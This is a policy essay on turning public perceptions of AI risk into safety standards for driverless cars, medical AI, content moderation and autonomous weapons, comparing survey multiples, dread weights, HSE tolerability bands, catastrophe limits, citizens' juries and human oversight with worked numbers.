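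Sympathy is selective, though. Newspapers name and picture a pedestrian killed by a driverless taxi, while the people who die in ordinary crashes during a five-year delay in introducing driverless cars appear only in statistics. Those people didn't consent to the delay, and cyclists can't opt out of their current exposure to human drivers. The principle that people exposed to a risk should decide whether to accept it therefore counts against strict standards as well as for them. Americans also can't consent on behalf of the foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might kill.

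Some arguments about risk may not be about safety. Slovic and colleagues mention a 1982 critique by Otway and Thomas, who thought the hidden issues were whether the institutions in charge were legitimate and whether hazards and benefits were distributed fairly. If people object to automated moderation because they don't think a private company should police public debate, a lower error rate won't satisfy them.

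### Are fears values or mistakes?

The legal dispute over risk regulation is largely about whether to treat public fear as a factual mistake or as a valid moral objection. For example, a man may be angry because a hospital let software decide that his mother should not have an operation. He may have misjudged how accurate the software is, but he may also be right that the hospital treated her with too little respect.

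In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan compares three theories of the role emotion plays in risk perception. In the first, people weigh costs and benefits sensibly, and emotion is a by-product of the result. In the second, which Kahan attributes to Sunstein, people lack the time and information to do this, so they rely on emotion and make predictable errors. Kahan prefers the third, in which emotion helps people see which position on a risk fits their values. He borrows from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. On this view, grief is an accurate response to the death of someone you love, and a person who felt none would not fully grasp the loss.

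Kahan and colleagues argue that expert cost-benefit analysis not only removes errors but also detaches the law from people's ideas of a good society. They think the best defence of Sunstein's programme is that it keeps risk regulation from becoming a fight over whose way of life the law endorses. That defence is worth taking seriously, because a country that based its rules for driverless cars on what cars mean to people might argue about them for a long time.

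In *Misfearing* (2006), a reply to these critics, Sunstein argues that the influence of culture on fear is a product of people's limited ability to reason, not an alternative explanation. One mechanism is social influence. Someone who fears surgical robots only because all their friends do has learned nothing about the robots, and may not be expressing a deeply held value either. Sunstein holds that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders".

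Kahan and colleagues later published an experiment that bears on this disagreement, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces the experiment back to the same debate. Participants had to interpret a small table of numbers. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited a person's politics, but very little if it didn't.

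This is a problem for Sunstein, because if fast, lazy thinking caused the errors, the better reasoners should have made fewer of them on both topics. But it helps Kahan less than it may seem to, because someone who misreads a table because of their politics has still made a mistake, and a regulator has no reason to copy it.

Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions as failures of reasoning. But they concede that democracy doesn't require respect for every culturally grounded perception, however mistaken. This concession puts the two sides closer together than their articles' titles suggest.

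Their theories may also each apply to different hazards. Americans don't divide along cultural lines over food colouring or radiation from mobile phones, and on such topics people who know more science tend to agree more with the experts, as Sunstein would expect. On climate change and gun control, people with stronger reasoning skills are more divided along cultural lines. Opinion on driverless cars could follow the first pattern, and opinion on autonomous weapons the second. Researchers could test this by checking, for each use of AI, whether well-informed people with different politics agree more than badly informed ones do.

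### Correcting facts and respecting values

The obvious compromise is to correct the public's factual errors and respect its values. That requires some way to tell them apart, since a person who says "driverless taxis are too dangerous" is expressing both a factual belief and a value. A useful test is to ask what people would want if they believed the facts. The drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues came close to this test. Most people dropped their objection when given evidence that the autonomous drone was more accurate, but about a third still refused it.

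Sunstein thinks cost-benefit analysis can apply the test to everyone at once, because it takes facts from science and values from what people pay to avoid risks. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay. Among 10,000 such workers, the extra risk causes one death a year on average, and together they receive $10 million for it, so an analyst would value a life at $10 million. This respects the workers' choices, but a pedestrian isn't paid for being put at risk. Workers who misjudge the danger will also accept the wrong wage, so the value placed on a life can include the same mistakes that Sunstein wants to keep out of regulation.

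#### Control

Many drivers overrate their own skill, and a safety standard doesn't have to accommodate that mistake. Wanting to decide for oneself whether to ride in a self-driving car is a value rather than a mistake. But a government can respect it just by letting people keep driving, without keeping self-driving cars from those who want them.

The difficult case is a driver who accepts that the machine is safer and still wants to steer. This preference is plainly a value, but cyclists and pedestrians share the added risk, and they have no control over the car whether a person or a machine is driving. Countries already accept some deaths for the sake of drivers' freedom when they set speed limits, so the preference isn't absurd. Wanting to steer even after accepting that the machine is safer shows that the preference is sincere, but it doesn't settle how many cyclists' deaths the preference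 could justify.

#### Dread

Public perceptions of risk can include factual errors, such as an exaggerated idea of how many people a technology could kill, and values, such as the objection to machines that decide to kill.

Fear of a technology can cause distress even when the technology is safe. A patient might lie awake for a week before an operation by a robot that is safer than a human surgeon. It would be odd to ignore that distress just because it comes from a false belief. But if standards became stricter whenever people were more afraid, a company could hold up a rival's product by frightening the public. Letting patients ask for a human surgeon would relieve the distress more directly than lowering the permitted error rate would.

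Ratings of danger can also partly express moral disapproval, and a regulator who answers them only with statistics will then miss the point.

#### Unfamiliarity

Caution about a new machine is often statistically justified. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. If a new self-driving car company had driven a million miles without such a crash, that would be very little evidence of safety, because average human drivers would also have none over that distance about four times out of five. People who want a wide safety margin from such a company are interpreting the evidence correctly.

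The required safety margin should shrink as the evidence grows. It would be a mistake to demand the same margin from a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles just because its cars still seem strange. It is unclear how regulators should treat the uncertainty that remains. For serious crashes, Waymo's record is consistent with its cars being about 7 to 90 times as safe as human drivers, and a regulator can't use statistics to decide whether to plan for the bottom or the middle of that range. The choice depends on whether it is worse to approve an unsafe car or delay a safe one, which is a question of values.

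### Do experts weigh risks better than the public?

If experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values, it matters who decides how heavily risk should count against benefit. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) showed 119 academic AI experts the same 71 statements about AI that 1,100 members of the German public had rated. They estimated how much people's overall view of AI depended on the risks and benefits they perceived. Risk had about half the weight of benefit for the public (0.36 against 0.70) and about a third for the experts (0.20 against 0.62).

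Experts seem to care less about risk, but the difference depends on the method. Those figures come from comparing people. When Brauner and colleagues compared the statements instead, risk had almost the same weight for both groups (0.48 for experts and 0.50 for the public), and experts gave slightly more weight to benefit (0.80 against 0.71). Their significance tests don't resolve the discrepancy, because they compare how positive the two groups are at the same levels of risk and benefit, not how much weight each group gives to them.

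The ratings themselves differ much more. These are the averages for five of the statements, from −100 to +100:

| In ten years, AI… | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Benefit, experts | Benefit, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 4.9 | 20.9 | 54.3 | 32.3 | 60.5 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | −11.1 | 36.1 | 54.6 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 3.6 |
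| decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 | 55.1 | 5.8 | 38.5 | −15.1 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65.0 | 56.4 | 10.0 | −18.2 | −40.0 | −40.7 |
| determines warfare | 72.0 | 66.4 | 1.1 | −23.0 | −45.2 | −50.6 |

If members of the public saw the same risks and benefits as experts, they would apparently reach much the same view without changing how they weigh the two. The equation for the public predicts how much they will value a development from its perceived risk and benefit. With the experts' risk and benefit ratings for AI that decides on treatments, it gives 1.4 − 0.504 × 12.8 + 0.710 × 55.1 ≈ 34, which is close to the experts' actual value of 38.5 and far from the public's −15.1. For self-driving cars, the same calculation gives 46, and the experts' value was 50.

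That may be a weaker reason to defer to experts than it seems. Risks and benefits sound like matters of fact, but the survey asked about the risk "for yourself personally", and a healthy AI researcher with good job prospects may really have less to fear than a 60-year-old patient or a taxi driver. The experts were also younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 against 51), and 78% of them were men. Few of them are likely to be specialists in road safety or surgery. People who expect a lot of good from AI are also more likely to choose it as a career. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so each average in the table is based on about 25 experts.

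Experts have even less claim to special authority over how to weigh harms against benefits. Someone can know how a neural network fails without knowing how many injuries a quicker commute is worth. Experts may have thought about such trade-offs for longer, which is a reason to listen to their arguments but not to count their preferences for more than other people's. Kahan and Slovic also believe that cultural worldviews influence how both experts and the public assess risk.

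A government that deferred to these experts would probably loosen its standards for self-driving cars and medical AI but tighten those for surveillance. The experts were much more positive than the public about AI that drives cars or decides on treatments, but far more negative about AI that supervises people's behaviour in public (−51.0 against the public's −21.9). Both groups disliked the idea of AI that controls messages or determines warfare.

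## Ways to build public risk judgments into a safety standard

A regulator who wants to give public judgments of risk some weight has to turn findings such as "people dread autonomous weapons" into rules that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. Regulators have several ways to do this, and most date from debates about chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

### A safety multiple from surveys

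The simplest method divides the risk from humans by the number of times safer people want the machine to be:

Permitted risk = human risk ÷ safety multiple

Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. If a standard required self-driving cars to be 4.5 times as safe, a multiple in line with the Korean and Chinese surveys, they could have at most 0.21 / 4.5 ≈ 0.047 such crashes per million miles.

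This rule is easy to understand, but a new company would struggle to show that it complies. Even with no serious crashes, it would need about 64 million miles to be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.047 per million miles. Showing only that its cars are safer than human drivers would take about 14 million miles. A high multiple therefore favours companies that already have large fleets.

The number is also unreliable. The survey averages ranged from 2.4 for injuries in China to 5.5 for deaths in South Korea, and a multiple for cars is a poor guide to other fields. In the Nigerian drone scenario, a multiple barely above 1 would satisfy most Americans, and perhaps no multiple would satisfy the remaining third or so. In content moderation, "4.5 times fewer mistakes" means little while users disagree about what counts as a mistake.

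The rule also doesn't account for what the extra safety costs or how many people die while regulators wait for it. A regulator could reduce those deaths by making the multiple a target to meet some years after launch instead of a condition for launching.

### Extra weight for dreaded deaths

Cost-benefit analysis takes costs into account, and it can give some deaths more weight than others. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing a road death at about £1 million and preventing a cancer death at twice that. The £1 million reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk.

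Suppose hospitals could have radiologists re-read scans that an AI has cleared, which would cost £15 million a year and prevent ten cancer deaths. If preventing each death is valued at £1 million, the benefit is £10 million and the measure fails a cost-benefit test. Giving these deaths a weight of 2 raises the benefit to £20 million, so the measure passes.

The weight can also lead to more deaths. If the same £15 million spent on safer road junctions would prevent 16 deaths, preventing them would be valued at £16 million. A government that could afford only one measure would choose the scans, and six more people would die each year.

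An analyst can make this decision without knowing the exact weight. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), a guide from Britain's finance ministry, recommends calculating the "switching value", the weight at which the decision changes. Here it is 1.5 (15 / 10), so the regulator only has to judge whether preventing a cancer death is worth more than 1.5 times as much as preventing a road death.

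#### Do people pay more to avoid dreaded deaths?

Studies disagree about whether people will pay more to prevent cancer deaths than other deaths. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence. An early British survey found that people would pay almost twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as to prevent the same number of road deaths. An American study found that they would pay three times as much for cancers that appear after five years and 1.5 times as much for those that appear after 25. Several other studies found no significant difference, as did three that inferred willingness to pay from house prices.

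McDonald and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they described different delays. People care less about a death that is decades away, which can hide any extra aversion to cancer. Their formula separates the two effects:

Value of preventing a cancer death ÷ value of preventing a road death = (1 + x) / (1 + r)ᵈ

Here x is the extra weight for cancer, r is the rate at which people discount the future, and d is how many years later the cancer death would occur. If 1 + x is 2.5 and r is 4%, the ratio is 1.69 for a death ten years away and 0.94 for one 25 years away. With a switching value of 1.5, the regulator should pay for the second reading in the first case but not the second.

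To estimate these effects, the researchers asked people to trade one risk against another. Someone who considers an extra 2-in-100,000 risk of dying on the road as bad as an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of dying of cancer gives cancer a weight of 2. McDonald and colleagues found that most of the extra weight came from the illness before a cancer death, and less from dread of the death itself.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the weight to AI, because a car crash or a missile usually kills without years of illness. British researchers asked people about rail accidents and fires in public places, which also kill quickly and which people seem to dread more than road accidents. People put a lower value on preventing those deaths than on preventing road deaths, which may be because they run a greater risk of dying on the road.

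Willingness to pay also reflects people's concern for their own safety. An American who will never be near a drone strike has no reason to pay for protection from one. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes two studies of dreaded deaths. One focused on people's preferences about their own safety, and the other asked them as citizens how society should choose which lives to save. Only the second kind of question makes much sense for weapons.

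#### Why dread ratings can't supply the weights

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, give regulators a reason to use these studies rather than calculate weights from ratings of dread. They reanalysed 175 people's ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, and found that both dread and perceived risk were lower for things that gave people more pleasure or economic benefit. The ratings seem to measure harm minus benefit rather than harm alone. An analyst who used them to weigh deaths, and then added the benefits separately, would count the benefits twice.

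Dread ratings were also almost unrelated to expected deaths, so making a technology safer might not make people dread it less. This result is less certain, because Gregory and Mendelsohn did find a link when they grouped the ratings into three levels.

### Tolerability bands

HSE's guide also sets two limits on risk that don't depend on a cost-benefit calculation. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Below the lower limit, it is "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually demand further action. Between the two, an operator may run the risk but must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

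The upper limit is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's interest. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. The bands therefore allow more risk when it is voluntary, but the upper limits differ only by a factor of ten, much less than the factor of 1,000 that Starr claimed to find.

South Korea's road death rate of 8.5 per 100,000 people is about 1 in 11,800, so human driving there would fall just below the upper limit for the public. If cars 4.5 times as safe replaced all human driving, the risk would be about 1 in 53,000, well inside the middle band. Cars would have to be 85 times as safe to reach the lower limit. But national averages are only a rough guide, because HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) tells assessors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk. For a driverless taxi company,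 that might be someone who works all day beside its busiest route.

A regulator who combines techniques can easily count the public's caution more than once. In the middle band, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove, a test from a 1949 court case about the National Coal Board. HSE doesn't define "gross", but suppose a court drew the line at three times the benefit. A company would then have to spend up to £3 million to prevent a death valued at £1 million, and up to £6 million if the death also carried a dread weight of 2.

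The limits matter less in practice than their precision suggests. HSE admits that they "rarely bite", because hazards that come near them usually cause public concern first. Concern can also lead HSE to act on risks far below the limits. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of dying from the use of gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE still took enforcement action, partly because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk to save money on safety checks. This response addresses unfairness that the average risk doesn't reflect, but it also means a company can't be sure that meeting the numerical limits will be enough.

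Risk bands suit cars and medical devices better than they suit content moderation and autonomous weapons. Wrongly deleted posts don't produce a death rate that a regulator could compare with the limit of 1 in 10,000. A country that applied the limit to autonomous weapons would have to decide whether "the public" includes foreign civilians.

### Stricter limits for accidents with many deaths

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish a fleet that kills ten people every year from one that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 1,000. For large accidents at major industrial sites, HSE proposed a separate limit, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure reflects the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames, after improvements.

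A regulator can extend the limit to other accidents with the formula in which the social cost of N deaths is Nᵅ. If frequency times social cost must never exceed a constant k, the highest permitted frequency F is:

F = k / Nᵅ

With α = 1, HSE's limit gives k = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01, so an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years. With α = 2, k is 0.5 and the limit becomes once in 2 million years. The fleet with the 1-in-100 chance would exceed even the milder limit by a factor of 1,000. But nobody has enough experience with fleets to show that a disastrous software update will happen less than once in 100,000 years. A more practical rule would limit the size of the accident, for example by requiring a company to install each update on a few cars first.

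The public seems to react to the size of a possible accident. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a liquefied gas terminal at Oxnard, California. According to the risk analysis, the site was very safe, but an extremely unlikely series of events could kill up to 70,000 people. The political process then led to a requirement to build the terminal away from any city.

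The case for setting α above 1 is less clear. If a technology will kill one of 100 villagers on average, it might be certain to kill the person who lives nearest, or it might have a 1% chance of killing everyone. The second is fairer because everyone faces the same risk, but it could wipe out the village. Lathrop reports that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, a preference for equal individual risks implies a preference for rare large accidents over frequent small ones.

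Slovic and colleagues objected that any formula based only on deaths also leaves out an accident's value as a warning. When students rated accidents with the same number of deaths, this value correlated at 0.94 with how serious the accidents seemed. The researchers recommend estimating an accident's wider consequences, such as new regulation and lost business, even if the estimates are rough. This approach can justify spending heavily to prevent small but frightening accidents. A company could also limit the wider consequences by hiding its accidents, so a standard based on those consequences would need compulsory reporting.

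### Scoring concerns and asking citizens

Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues tried to put deaths and public concern into one index, which Slovic and colleagues describe:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score for one component, such as deaths, illness, dread or unknown risk, and each w is its weight. Suppose system A scores 4 for deaths and 8 for dread, while system B scores 7 and 3. If deaths get 80% of the weight, B is riskier (6.2 against 4.8). If both components get equal weight, A is riskier (6 against 5). Fischhoff and colleagues also found that the ranking of energy technologies depended on the weights, and they considered the choice of weights political.

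HM Treasury built a tool based on the psychometric model, in which officials score six concerns from 1 to 5: familiarity, understanding, fairness, dread, control and trust. They don't add up the scores, because the concerns overlap and a total would hide what is worrying people. Officials can then respond to each concern separately. For example, people who feel they lack control might need the right to refuse. If people's fear is out of line with the evidence, they might need reassurance but not tighter controls.

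If people remain worried, HM Treasury suggests telling them what else the money could buy and asking whether the extra safety is worth its cost. If they still support it, the Treasury says, that may be a legitimate reason to spend more. Surveys are a poor way to ask this because respondents have little time to learn about the alternatives. A citizens' panel gives a small, varied group several days to question experts and argue with each other.

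In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester considered AI in four settings: stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared less accurate systems that explained their decisions well with more accurate systems that explained little or nothing. They generally put accuracy first in the two medical settings, but thought explanations were at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice. So people can still want different standards for different domains after days of evidence, not just when they answer a survey quickly.

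A panel's usefulness for a safety standard depends on the question it is asked. The more recent People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 people who met around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, considered AI in general. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI, which an engineer can't test a system against. A panel on driverless taxis could instead decide how many additional deaths from delayed deployment it would accept in return for a wider safety margin.

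The votes of such small groups are imprecise. If the public were evenly split, a random jury of 18 could easily vote 12 to 6 either way. Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of witnesses. People outside the panel still have the opinions they had before, so a standard that satisfies the panel may still be unpopular.

### Does human oversight catch errors?

Requiring a human to supervise the AI responds directly to people's wish for control, and it is easy to write into law. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how many mistakes the supervisor corrects and how many the supervisor adds:

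Error rate after oversight = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and w is the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Suppose an AI gets 10% of 1,000 decisions wrong. A supervisor who catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions reduces the total from 100 errors to 59. If the AI gets only 1% wrong, the same supervisor catches five errors and adds about ten, so the total rises from 10 to about 15.

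Experiments suggest this is a real danger. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the humans were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments studied joint work rather than supervisors with a duty to intervene, so they are only indirect evidence about legal oversight.

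Supervisors also miss errors because they trust the machine. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. American investigators found that the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car had been looking at a phone.

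People may not notice how little control they have. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that about 70% of people chose to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, compared with just under half when they couldn't. It made little difference whether they could change a forecast by ten points or only two.

Giving people control can be useful even if it only reassures them. In those experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts did better overall because they used the algorithm more. A stop button might similarly persuade someone to take a safe driverless taxi instead of driving home tired. But a regulator shouldn't allow a less safe car because it has a stop button, and should check that pressing the button on a busy road doesn't cause a crash.

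A standard can distinguish the two kinds of control by testing supervisors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. Hospitals could do the same with scans that an AI had deliberately mislabelled, and armies could insert false targets during exercises. The results would show how c changes when supervisors have less time. Limiting what supervisors can do also prevents some mistakes. A soldier who can cancel an AI's strikes but not order new ones may wrongly spare a military target, but can't add a civilian one.

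### Judging the techniques

In their 1980 guide for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff and colleagues proposed seven criteria for methods of deciding what risk is acceptable. A method should be comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions and conducive to learning. No technique does well on all seven:

| Technique | Main strength | Main weakness |
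|---|---|---|
| Safety multiple | Practical: one number to test against | Not comprehensive: ignores costs and delay |
| Dread weight | Open to evaluation: anyone can redo the sum | Logic: ratings may count benefits twice |
| Tolerability bands | Compatible with institutions: regulators already use them | Hard to evaluate: "gross" has no definition |
| Multiple-death limit | More comprehensive: covers catastrophes | Impractical: rare software failures leave no record |
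| Citizens' panel | Politically acceptable: affected people take part | Impractical for frequent decisions |
| Human oversight | Politically acceptable: answers the wish for control | Logic: may add more errors than it removes |

Fischhoff and colleagues also concluded that choosing a method is a political decision, because each method favours particular interests. For example, a high safety multiple protects the company with the largest fleet, and compulsory oversight protects overseers' jobs. The researchers recommended using several methods together.

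Tolerability bands are probably the best framework for driverless taxis. The upper limit could be the risk from a careful human driver, with a duty to keep reducing risk below that level. Releasing software updates gradually would limit the size of an accident, and a citizens' panel could decide how much extra safety is worth paying for. Remote supervisors would count towards the safety case only if tests showed that they prevented crashes. Content moderation needs a panel to help write the rules and regulators to measure how often appeals correct mistakes. For autonomous weapons, a government could require a minimum accuracy and test its supervisors, but it would first have to decide whether to allow machines to choose human targets.
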